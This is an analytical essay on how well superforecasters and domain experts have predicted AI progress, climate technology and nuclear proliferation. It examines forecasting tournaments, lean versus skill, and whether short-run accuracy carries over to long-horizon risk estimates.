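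The surprise about revenue seems partly separate from the surprise about AI capabilities. The AI Digest's readers were nearly right about most benchmarks but expected only about half the revenue that the companies earned, so underestimating the models can't fully explain their error. They mostly assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances exceptionally fast, had the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

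Superforecasters as a group took part in only two of these tests, the XPT and LEAP. In the invented example, two misses with an assumed correlation of one third leave the reader at 63%. Adding the Hypermind professionals, who use similar methods, makes three misses. At the same correlation, these are worth 1.8 independent misses and leave the reader at 71%. Nobody has measured that correlation. A reader who thinks the misses in 2025 and 2026 merely continued the earlier surprise should stay closer to 50%.

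The sets of forecasts share forecasters as well as surprises. Forty-five researchers answered both the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes another survey that recontacted people who had answered in 2016. Lifland made a forecast for the Hypermind questions and later co-wrote *AI 2027*. Some XPT teams followed Ajeya Cotra's views on computing costs, and she came third in the AI Digest's survey. FRI drew the superforecasters for both the XPT and LEAP from the same small population, so some people probably took part in both.

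Overlap between panels makes it harder to generalise about superforecasters, because a second mistake by the same person is little evidence about anyone else. But it is the only way to find out whether people learn from their mistakes, since two panels with no members in common can each make the same mistake for the first time.

A median also doesn't show how much forecasters disagree. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in LEAP forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A quarter of the superforecasters predicted a record of at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030, so the evidence against the group's median is much weaker against that quarter.

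### Whether superforecasters changed their minds

LEAP asked its panellists one question twice, in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. They predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times.

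| Group | Average in 2025 | Average in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, which closed roughly half of the gap between the two groups. When superforecasters picked the likeliest level in 2025, their most common choice was 7, a "technology of the decade", with 38%. By 2026 it was 8, a "technology of the century", with 43%. But nearly three-quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their first answer, and 11% lowered it by more than one.

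On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. Their median year for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. They also expected the fastest progress of any group in LEAP forecasts of AI's own forecasting ability, which FRI published in February 2026. Their median year for AI to beat human superforecasters on FRI's ForecastBench was 2028, although Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects to calling them "bullish". *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by July FRI had announced that AI was probably level with skilled human forecasters on that benchmark. Since AI had probably only drawn level, 2028 could still turn out to be right.

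These changes are a reason not to treat the 0.38% forecast from 2022 as the superforecasters' current opinion, but they are weaker evidence about whether superforecasters still lean low. Someone who gives fast progress a 10% chance, and will learn the answer next year, should expect a 10% chance of raising the forecast to 100% and a 90% chance of lowering it to zero, which average out to no change. One upward revision is therefore normal after a surprise, but a forecaster who has to revise upward year after year was probably too low all along. Forecasters have revised their answers to the Richter scale question only once so far. That question is also about AI's importance to society, not its abilities, so they could raise their answers for reasons unrelated to benchmarks.

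### Whether AI is an exception

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work well elsewhere seem to fail. Alexander thinks the best human forecasters and the best AI forecasting systems have underestimated AI every year. Alexander's examples include a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. Alexander also reports that some experts don't think there is a problem to explain.

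The Millennium forecast proves little on its own, because a 5% event should happen once in 20 such cases. A run of low forecasts is also less remarkable when it contains perhaps three surprises instead of dozens. An unbiased forecaster with an even chance of being too low in each of three independent periods will be too low in all three one time in eight. But the size of the errors is harder to attribute to chance. The results for MATH in 2022 and FrontierMath in 2026 were far above what most forecasters expected, and an unbiased forecaster should sometimes have been wrong by as much in the other direction.

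"Every year" is too strong, though, given the AI Digest's results for 2025. That group's success suggests that the difficulty of forecasting AI comes less from AI itself than from forecasters' habits. General forecasters learn to distrust dramatic trends and expect a return to normal, which is usually wise in politics. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the people with the best records on AI did well "simply by taking log-linear graphs seriously", meaning they assumed steady exponential growth would continue even when the results sounded like science fiction.

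Nardo's main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. In the scenario, AI companies earn enough by 2023 to pay for training runs costing more than $100 million. In 2022, the XPT's superforecasters gave a median forecast of $35 million for the most expensive run by the end of 2024. Most of the scenario's technical predictions came true, but most of its predictions about politics and culture did not. Kokotajlo is famous partly because the technical predictions succeeded, so some of that success may be luck, as with the winner of any large tournament.

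Forecasting by extending a trend also fails if the trend ends. AI has improved quickly through most of the years in these records, so people who expected fast progress have had few chances to be wrong. A slowdown would test them as the past few years have tested superforecasters.

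## Comparing groups with each other and with the outcome

The 2022 tournament already includes a small test of people who expect fast progress. Climate technology developed more slowly than either group had forecast, and superforecasters came closer on those questions, while domain experts came closer on AI. Neither group had a clear lead across all 38 resolved questions.

### The scores on all 38 questions

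The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. If scores followed a bell curve, the typical member of the most accurate group would have been more accurate than about 57% of the least accurate group.

FRI also asked educated members of the public the same questions. They scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the gap between the 50th percentile and the 3rd, so the questions could detect a large difference in accuracy.

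Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the groups. On these questions, combining many people's forecasts would have helped far more than choosing the right kind of person to ask.

How answers are combined matters most when some of them are careless. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, found that using the median instead of the mean on ForecastBench questions improved the public's Brier score from 0.159 to 0.145, but the superforecasters' only from 0.112 to 0.111. A few wild answers can shift a mean a lot, and superforecasters presumably give fewer of them. Neither method corrects an error that nearly everyone makes in the same direction, which is why the tournament's medians on the AI questions were still too low.

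### Two simple rules

Individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms. One predicted no change, and the other extended the current trend. FRI says the algorithms did well because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, and others were about quantities that change slowly.

Suppose a tournament asks about ten independent events, each with a true probability of 3%. The no-change rule gives every event 0%, while a perfect forecaster gives each one 3%. There is a 74% chance that none of the events happens. If none does, the rule gets a perfect Brier score of 0 and the forecaster gets 0.0009. In the long run, the forecaster beats the rule by only 0.0009 per question. With the log score, the rule would receive an infinite penalty if even one event happened. Losing to the no-change rule on such questions is therefore very weak evidence of bad judgement.

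For slow-moving quantities, past figures already contain most of what can be known, and a person who adjusts them may add more noise than information. Participants also had little time for research. The call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. Spread evenly over 59 questions, that minimum is 37 to 49 minutes per question, including time spent arguing with others. Combining the forecasts removed some of the noise. There was weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend.

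Forecasters of COVID-19 deaths had a similar problem. Simple rules are hardest to beat over short periods, when little has time to change. Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues (2021) tested several teams' predictions for the United States and found that none beat a simple statistical benchmark one week ahead, but some did three or four weeks ahead, especially during the first wave.

The no-change rule would have done terribly on AI. The record on the MATH benchmark was about 50% when the tournament began, so the rule would have predicted about 50%. The AI experts' median forecast was 80%, and the result was 94.8%. A forecaster who understands nothing about AI and is extremely biased against predicting progress can still score well overall if most of the questions are about things that change little.

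### What a comparison removes

Comparing two groups on the same questions removes the effect of the questions' difficulty, because hard questions worsen both groups' scores. A surprise is more complicated. We can write a group's penalty, where lower is better, as

penalty = skill term + exposure × surprise + noise

The skill term is lower for better forecasters, and a group's exposure is how much the surprise hurts or helps it. Subtracting one group's penalty from the other's cancels the surprise only if both groups were equally exposed to it.

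A group's exposure depends on its lean. Suppose the evidence available in 2022 supports a forecast of 60 points on a test. The Cautious group forecasts 60, while the Bold group forecasts 70 because its members expect every technology to advance quickly.

| Result | Bold's squared error | Cautious's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 400 |
| 40 | 900 | 400 |
| Average, if both results are equally likely | 500 | 400 |

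Cautious is the better group in the long run, but Bold wins easily whenever progress is fast. If a group leans by l points and the result is s points above the reasonable forecast, its squared error is

(s − l)² = s² − 2ls + l²

The s² term is the same for both groups, so it cancels when they are compared. The −2ls term remains unless the groups have the same lean, and it favours the group with the higher forecast whenever s is large and positive. In the long run, a lean adds l² to a group's average squared error.

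Suppose instead that Bold had studied the subject and found good evidence for 70. Its forecast would then reflect skill, but the forecasts, the result and the scores would be the same as before. We can't tell from one surprise which story is true. A second surprise in the opposite direction would help, because two equal and opposite values of s make the −2ls terms cancel when we add the errors. The totals would then be 1,000 for Bold and 800 for Cautious.

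In epidemics, such reversals happen within months. According to UMass Amherst, COVID-19 models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. Ranking the models by accuracy would therefore have favoured those with high forecasts during a rise and those with low forecasts during a fall. Only the ensemble, which combined the models, was more accurate than the baseline forecast in every location.

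AI has had no comparable reversal. In Todd's comparison for 2025 and 2026, the ranking runs from superforecasters at the low end to company leaders at the high end. Groups that differed only in their lean could have produced this ranking. When surprises are small, a lean helps a forecaster little. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that in the AI Digest's survey for 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did very slightly worse than the others, though the difference was not significant.

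### Hydrogen and captured carbon

Forecasters in the tournament predicted the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity and the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture directly from the air that year. The table also includes the question about the largest AI experiment, with the range of costs estimated earlier.

| Question | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Result |
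|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Direct air capture, million tonnes of CO₂ a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Cost of the largest AI experiment | $35 million | $60 million | About $80 million to $115 million |

The experts expected faster development than the superforecasters did on all three questions. Their forecast for hydrogen was lower by a factor of 1.3, and their forecasts for captured carbon and AI spending were higher by factors of 1.9 and 1.7. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

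Comparing two hypotheses shows how much this should matter. The first is that experts lean toward fast progress. Given how AI and climate technology turned out, that would give them, say, a 90% chance of beating the superforecasters on AI and a 90% chance of losing to them on climate. The second is that experts know their fields better, which would give them, say, a 70% chance of winning in each. Their win on AI is only 1.3 times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second (0.9/0.7), so it hardly distinguishes the two. Their loss on climate is 3 times as likely under the first (0.9/0.3). Together, the two results favour the first hypothesis by about 4 to 1.

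That calculation counts the two climate questions as one result, which seems right to me. High interest rates or slow construction would hold back both hydrogen plants and carbon capture, so the second miss may add little evidence beyond the first. The figure for captured carbon is also so small that a few large plants opening on time could have changed it completely.

In their climate forecasts, the superforecasters expected less progress than the experts did, but they still overestimated it, by a factor of 1.7 for hydrogen and 32 for captured carbon. Superforecasters therefore do not always underestimate new technology. If they do have a consistent tendency to expect too little, it is probably specific to AI.

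Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the tournament, writes in an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten that many superforecasters thought the recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. Sceptics also recalled that the internet and other technologies had affected economic growth less than people predicted. The same suspicion would have made their forecasts on hydrogen and carbon capture more accurate, but they evidently didn't apply it strongly enough.

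### Whether these were the same experts

The experts' AI and climate forecasts came mostly from different people, which weakens the argument that experts tend to expect fast progress in every field. The panel had 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate, plus 15 generalists who studied long-run risks. If FRI's climate medians come from the climate specialists alone, they summarize at most nine people's forecasts. The median of nine forecasts is the fifth highest, so one or two people with different opinions could have closed much of the gap with the superforecasters on hydrogen.

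An AI specialist and a climate specialist may share a bias even if they never forecast the same question. People often choose to work on a technology because they expect it to become important, so specialists in each field may expect too much of their own technology while having ordinary views about other technologies. A climate specialist's mistake may therefore be relevant to an AI specialist's reliability, although the AI specialist could reasonably say that the mistake has nothing to do with AI.

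The AI forecasts give this explanation some support. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that AI experts generally expected AI to reach certain abilities somewhat sooner than the other participants did. Their 9% forecast for artificial general intelligence by 2030 was three times the median for experts from all fields. However, the experts' $60 million forecast for AI spending was also higher than the superforecasters', and it came from a pool that included experts from other fields. The whole expert panel may therefore share some of the lean.

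FRI could test this with individual forecasters' answers. If the people who forecast high on AI also forecast high on hydrogen and carbon capture, the tendency to forecast high is general. If only specialists forecast high, and only in their own fields, enthusiasm for their subject is the better explanation.

Until then, the 4 to 1 is too strong. Suppose there is an even chance that the climate result has no bearing on AI experts, and that in that case a win and a loss on climate are equally likely under both hypotheses. The probability of the loss is then 70% under the lean hypothesis (halfway between 90% and 50%) and 40% under the skill hypothesis. The climate result therefore favours a lean by 1.75 to 1, and both results together favour it by a little over 2 to 1. A reader who began with no opinion should suspect a lean, but should still give nearly a one-in-three chance that the experts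 won on AI because they knew more.

### Who counts as an expert

The call for participants invited people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally", and encouraged anyone unsure whether they qualified to apply. It didn't require a record in machine learning. Two independent analysts screened applicants by their publications and work history. In the year before the tournament, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

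McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, although he met only a small fraction of the participants. FRI says the panel included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories. The advertised pay ranged from $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Someone who earned $2,000 for the minimum hours would make $42 to $56 an hour, which probably wouldn't attract a well-paid AI researcher who wasn't already interested in the subject.

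Selecting people for their interest in AI risk can skew a panel's forecasts even if its members are no more or less skilled than other researchers. Suppose half of 1,000 AI researchers expect fast progress. Expecting fast progress makes people more likely to worry about AI, so 8% of that half study existential risk, compared with 2% of the other half. A panel that recruits everyone who studies existential risk has 40 people who expect fast progress and 10 who don't, so 80% of the panel expects fast progress, compared with 50% of the field. If progress turns out to be fast, the panel will look better informed than the field.

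AI Impacts' survey of machine learning researchers in the summer of 2022 suggests that something like this happened. They probably knew more about the technology than most of the XPT's experts, but still expected AI to reach several milestones much later than it did. Their questions were different, so the comparison is rough, but technical knowledge alone didn't prevent the mistake.

The superforecasters may lean the opposite way because of how they were selected. They earned the title mostly on short-run questions, and most things stay roughly the same over a year. Someone who habitually expects little change will do well on such questions, as the no-change rule did in the XPT.

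Dropping out is also a form of self-selection, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Those who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject, and those who left could have had quite different views.

Analysts then have to choose which experts' forecasts to report. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* uses all 14 to 19 experts who answered each question, because only five to seven of them specialised in AI. The larger group gives a steadier median but includes experts in other fields.

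FRI's newer panel, LEAP, solves part of the problem by surveying the same people repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that this could help distinguish real changes of mind from noise and identify the experts who respond best to new evidence. But it can't correct the original selection. If a panel began with too many people who expect fast progress, surveying them again will measure the same unrepresentative group more precisely.

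### Shifting weight or correcting both groups

Relative accuracy, meaning how the groups scored against each other, is a reason to change each group's weight. A reader who weighted the two medians equally would have expected the largest AI experiment to cost $47.5 million. Raising the experts' weight to 80% would have produced $55 million, still well short of the $80 million or more that the experiment probably cost. Changing the weights could not have closed that gap, because a weighted average can't be higher than the highest forecast in it.

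The same change of weight would have made the captured-carbon forecast worse, raising it from 0.46 to 0.54 million tonnes when the answer was 0.01. The experts' lead on AI therefore supports giving AI experts more weight on AI questions, but it is a poor reason to prefer experts on technology in general.

Absolute accuracy, meaning how close the forecasts came to what happened, can justify an answer outside the range of both groups' forecasts. The superforecasters' median for AI spending was too low by a factor of about 2.7, taking the middle of the estimated range. If the record and the reader's prior expectation of no systematic error deserve equal weight, the correction to the superforecasters' next forecast of this kind is to multiply it by the square root of 2.7, or about 1.6. Multiplying by the full 2.7 would assume, from one surprise, that the same error will always recur.

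Corrections also have to be specific to a subject, since the climate forecasts would have needed one in the opposite direction. The COVID-19 models predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising, but scaling up every later forecast to compensate would have made the errors worse as soon as deaths began to fall.

In the tournament, superforecasters and experts disagreed about 2024 scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, but according to a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, their forecasts for the same tests in 2030 differed little or not at all. The 2030 results will therefore help little in deciding which group deserves more weight, though they can still show how far off both groups were.

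## Evidence on whether short-run accuracy carries over to long horizons

There is good evidence that skill at short-run forecasting lasts from one year to the next, but very little evidence on whether it helps people forecast events decades ahead.

### Skill from one season to the next

IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored a geopolitical forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won it. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the team's forecasters across successive seasons.

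| Seasons compared | Forecasters | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 270 | 0.72 |
| 2 and 3 | 209 | 0.68 |
| 3 and 4 | 511 | 0.71 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that one season's scores predicted the next season's perfectly, and 0 would mean that they did not help predict them. Karvetski and colleagues also cite Mellers and colleagues (2015) and Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), who found that past accuracy is the best predictor of future accuracy.

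Some of this persistence comes from effort. Each score in the table is a person's average accuracy multiplied by the share of the season's questions they answered. Suppose Nadia and Piotr are both 0.3 standard deviations better than average on the questions they answer, but Nadia answers 80% of the questions every season and Piotr answers 20%. Their scores will always be 0.24 and 0.06, although they forecast equally well. The correlation for accuracy alone could therefore be lower than 0.7.

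Past accuracy was a much weaker guide to single forecasts, with an average correlation of only 0.13, because luck dominates the result on any one question but largely cancels out over a season. A forecaster's strong record is therefore a good reason to expect another strong record next year, but a much weaker reason to believe a particular forecast, such as the one for human extinction.

The tournament's questions stayed open for weeks or months, so the correlations show that people who were good at short-run questions in one year were still good at them in the next. The comparison didn't include any forecasts made ten years ahead.

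For questions that won't resolve in time, one could judge forecasters by their reasoning instead of their results. Karvetski and colleagues used a language model to check more than 55,000 written explanations for 60 patterns, such as extreme confidence or oversimplifying. A score built from these patterns had an average correlation of 0.55 with forecasters' accuracy. It was better at identifying weak forecasters than at identifying the very best.

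Anyone could apply such a score to explanations of forecasts for 2100, but good reasoning about world politics may differ from good reasoning about AI. One pattern that counted heavily against forecasters was the "inside view", reasoning from the details of a case instead of from similar past cases. But in 2022 many superforecasters compared AI with earlier waves of hype, which seems to have made their forecasts worse.

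### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Tetlock also collected much longer-range forecasts, which nobody could fully score until 2022. In 1988 he asked 13 people how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare and test nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he gave 34 people a similar list and added 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) compared specialists in each subject with well-educated people from other fields.

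The table gives their Brier scores. The "base-rate rule" uses the share of events that happened by that date as its forecast for every question. No one could have known that share in advance.

| Subject | Years ahead | Share that happened | Base-rate rule | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
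| | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Forecasters' scores worsen at longer horizons partly because more events have time to happen, so comparing their scores with the base-rate rule's is fairer. At 25 years, the nuclear specialists' error was 50% smaller than the rule's, and the non-specialists' was 20% smaller. On the border questions, both groups beat the rule by 36% at ten years but by only 12% at 25.

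A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), measured how well the forecasts separated events that happened from events that didn't. The score is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had been given a higher probability than a randomly chosen event that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. As the forecast horizon lengthened from 5 to 25 years, the nuclear specialists' score fell only from 0.98 to 0.97, while the non-specialists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, the score fell from 0.86 to 0.75 for both specialists and non-specialists.

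This study is the best direct evidence that an early advantage can last. The nuclear specialists were ahead at five years and still ahead at 25, while the border specialists had no advantage at any horizon. However, the study covered only two subjects, and each person forecast all three horizons for the same countries in one sitting. It therefore did not test whether short-run skill on one subject predicts long-run skill on another, which people assume when they use benchmark forecasts to judge extinction forecasts.

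The evidence beyond ten years is also thinner than it looks in the table. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. Counting each country once for each year in which Tetlock asked about it gives five events, four of which happened within ten years of the forecast. Pakistan's tests came one year after the 1997 forecasts. Only North Korea's 2006 test, 18 years after the 1988 forecasts, counts as an event in the 25-year results but not in the ten-year results, and only four specialists made forecasts in 1988. The rest of the long-range evidence is about countries that never built a bomb. Specialists gave these countries an average chance of 9% over 25 years, compared with 13% from non-specialists.

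Tetlock and colleagues calculate that luck would produce the nuclear specialists' lead less than once in 1,000 times. But their test counts 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as separate observations, even though the same country can appear six times. They acknowledge that their samples are small, and they chose subjects that change slowly to give forecasters a reasonable chance of predicting well. Participants spent only about a minute on each country, so more careful forecasts might have been more accurate.

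The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested why expertise helped in forecasting nuclear weapons but not border changes. It should be most useful when causes are regular enough for a specialist to learn but not obvious to everyone. A country needs certain technology and strong motives to build a bomb, while borders change for many unrelated reasons. Tetlock and colleagues find this persuasive. They add that expertise would have been almost useless if every country had been as hard to predict as Iran, to which specialists gave a 52% chance and non-specialists 46%.

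By that standard, parts of AI forecasting resemble forecasting nuclear proliferation. The cost of computing and the effect of computing on test scores have followed fairly regular trends, which specialists had studied. Forecasters have no past cases of extinction from which to learn such regularities. If forecasting extinction resembles forecasting border changes, the study gives no reason to prefer AI experts to generalists, or the reverse.

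The study also can't show whether anyone is good at estimating very small probabilities. Participants had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and Tetlock told them to round down to zero if they thought the chance was closer to zero than to 10%. On that scale, the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% for extinction from AI would both have been zero.

### How accurate forecasters saw nuclear war

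In 1997 Tetlock also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. This question is more like the extinction forecasts, because it covered up to 100 years and asked about an event that had not happened since 1945.

| Years ahead | Non-specialists | Specialists in proliferation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 5% |
| 25 | 18% | 11% |
| 50 | 30% | 29% |
| 100 | 42% | 40% |

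The specialists forecast proliferation better than the other group, and also gave lower risks of nuclear war over 10 and 25 years. But over 50 and 100 years, the two groups agreed almost completely, so knowing which was more skilled gives a reader little help in choosing between their forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that this knowledge can't reduce our uncertainty about nuclear war by 2047 or 2097.

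Some of the agreement may come from faulty arithmetic. If an event has the same probability f in every period, and the periods are independent, its probability over T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T

A constant 5% chance per decade compounds to 40% over a century, matching the specialists' forecast. A constant 13% chance compounds to 75%, far above the non-specialists' 42%. Averages can mislead here, because if half the non-specialists had said 0% for the first decade and half had said 26%, consistent forecasts for the century would have averaged only 48%. On the questions about countries and borders, most people who gave a five-year chance of at least 10% raised it too little for longer periods, and the proliferation specialists came closest to the compounding formula.

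The specialists scored better on nuclear war because they gave low probabilities to something that didn't happen. The absence of nuclear war until 2022 was only 1.09 times as likely under their 25-year forecast as under the non-specialists' (0.89/0.82), so it is very weak evidence that the specialists' estimate was better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average Brier score over the two horizons of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the non-specialists.

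General beliefs seemed to matter more as the horizon grew. Participants rated how fragile or robust they thought nuclear deterrence was. Those who thought it more fragile gave higher risks of war, and the strength of this correlation rose from 0.55 for ten-year forecasts to 0.77 for 100-year forecasts. The increase is uncertain with only 34 people, but it makes sense. Forecasters can reason from current governments and conflicts when predicting the next decade, but have little to go on for the next century except a general view of how the world works. Scores on short-run questions rarely test such views.

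### Other records of long-range forecasts

Long-range accuracy is hard to measure from old predictions, though using them would be quicker than waiting for new ones to fall due. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the research in 2019, in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, and found that many past forecasts were too vague to score. Open Philanthropy had also commissioned a study of long-range forecasts, but its results were hard to learn from for some of the same reasons. Open Philanthropy points out that even a precise forecast can become impossible to check if a government no longer measures something reliably by the time the forecast falls due.

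Forecasting websites keep better records, but comparing horizons is still difficult because people ask different questions about next month than about the next decade. Long-range questions may be about rare events, which make Brier scores look better, or about fast-changing technology, which makes them look worse. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, analysed these records and found too many confounding factors to draw a confident conclusion. It warns against using its results as a formula for correcting long-term forecasts.

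A better test would ask the same people about the same quantities at several horizons. Metaculus began such a project in 2022, collecting forecasts of 30 measures, such as world population and carbon emissions, for 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. Only the first two dates have passed, so the project can't yet show accuracy at ten years or more.

Its results for 2025 differ greatly by subject. The professional forecasters' median for objects launched into space that year was 4,300, and the actual number was about 4,510. Their median for the largest AI training run was 2.9 × 10²⁵ operations, about one-seventeenth of Epoch AI's estimate for the largest known run. Both forecasts had the same horizon, so the subject evidently mattered a great deal. A single curve for how accuracy declines with time would hide such differences.

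*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* therefore seems right to describe the use of track records on long-horizon questions as "an open problem".

### Accuracy and opinions in the 2022 tournament

The XPT collected short-run forecasts and estimates of extinction risk from the same people. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' views on risks by 2100. The correlations between short-run accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

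The correlations relate short-run accuracy to opinions about 2100, and nobody yet knows which of those opinions are correct. They therefore don't prove that accuracy fails to carry over. Suppose the true risk is 1%. Two forecasters who were accurate in the short run say 0.9% and 1.1%, and two who were inaccurate say 0.1% and 1.9%. Both pairs average 1%, so accuracy has no correlation with the size of the estimate. Yet accuracy has carried over, because the accurate pair is much closer to the truth.

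A better check would be to compare agreement among the most accurate participants with agreement among the least accurate. If accuracy carries over and they are all estimating the same number, the most accurate should agree more. Agreement alone would still be weak evidence, since members of the same small community may agree for social reasons.

A strong correlation between accuracy and low estimates of extinction risk would also be hard to interpret. People who habitually expect little change would have scored well on the resolved questions, as the no-change rule did, and would probably also have given low risk estimates. Their habit would produce the correlation whether or not it is a good guide to 2100.

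Someone who expected every technology to advance quickly would have scored well on the AI questions and badly on the hydrogen and carbon capture questions. If such people also worry more about AI, that worry could correlate positively with accuracy on AI questions and negatively with accuracy on climate questions, and the two correlations could cancel out in overall accuracy.

Noise is another reason to expect weak correlations. The reliability of a set of scores, in the statistical sense, is the share of their variation that comes from real differences in skill. If the risk estimates themselves contain no noise, then

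observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the accuracy scores)

With 169 people, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.08, so a correlation must exceed about 0.15 to be significant.

| Reliability of accuracy scores | A true correlation of 0.4 appears as | Chance of a significant result | Largest true correlation compatible with an observed zero |
|---|---|---|---|
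| 0.5 | 0.28 | 96% | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 82% | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 37% | 0.48 |

The tournament would probably have detected a true correlation of 0.4 if reliability is 0.3, but would probably have missed it if reliability is 0.1.

The Good Judgment data give a rough idea of which row is realistic. Past accuracy correlated at 0.13 with the accuracy of single forecasts. If the past scores had a reliability of 0.7, a single question's reliability is 0.13²/0.7, or about 0.024. An average over n independent questions has a reliability of about n/(n + 40), the same expression as the weight on a forecaster's record in the shrinkage formula. For 38 independent questions, the reliability is about 0.49.

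The reliability of the XPT's scores was probably below 0.5. If shared surprises reduce the 38 questions to the equivalent of nine independent ones, the estimate drops to 0.18. Not everyone answered every question, and the participants may have differed less in skill than the Good Judgment Project's volunteers did, both of which would also lower reliability. A value between 0.1 and 0.3 therefore seems more likely.

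So the result makes it unlikely that accurate forecasters lean strongly toward high or low risk estimates, but the test could easily have missed a moderate tendency. The test is much weaker for smaller groups. With the 29 AI experts behind the final extinction median, the standard error would be about 0.19, so a true correlation of 0.4 would be hard to detect even with perfectly reliable scores.

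*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about digital minds (AI systems with experiences of their own), measured how well participants predicted their peers' answers. Their scores were mostly unrelated to their beliefs about digital minds, except that better predictors expected the number of digital minds to grow faster. But each person's score came from only two questions, so noise could have hidden even a fairly strong connection.

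The questions due in 2030 will allow the Forecasting Research Institute to compare forecasters' short-run accuracy with their accuracy over eight years, although that is still much shorter than 78 years. The comparison should also cross subjects, because comparing AI forecasts only with other AI forecasts would partly count the same mistake twice. If people who did well on nuclear weapons and climate in 2024 also do well on AI in 2030, that would be much better evidence of a general skill.

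### From AI capabilities to politics

The chance that AI causes human extinction depends on how capable AI becomes and on what governments, companies and the public do. Nardo argues that people with excellent records on AI capabilities have much worse records on politics, economics and culture, and that these subjects now matter more. Forecasters can't extend a trend line to answer open questions such as whether the United States and China will negotiate or race, how the public will react to a serious warning, and whether job losses will cause a populist backlash.

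Nardo's main evidence is a list of predictions from Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*.

| Prediction | Nardo's verdict |
|---|---|
| Chatbots learn to reason in written notes, then become agents | Right |
| AI companies earn enough by 2023 to pay for training runs of over $100 million | Right |
| The largest training run in 2024 uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | Right |
| 2026 is the age of the AI assistant | Right |
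| Chatbots talk about their feelings, and companies shape what they say | Right |
| AI propaganda surges | Mostly wrong |
| The internet splits along ideological lines | Wrong |
| AI censorship and personalised feeds sort people into bubbles | Wrong |
| AI persuasion shifts people's political views | Probably wrong |

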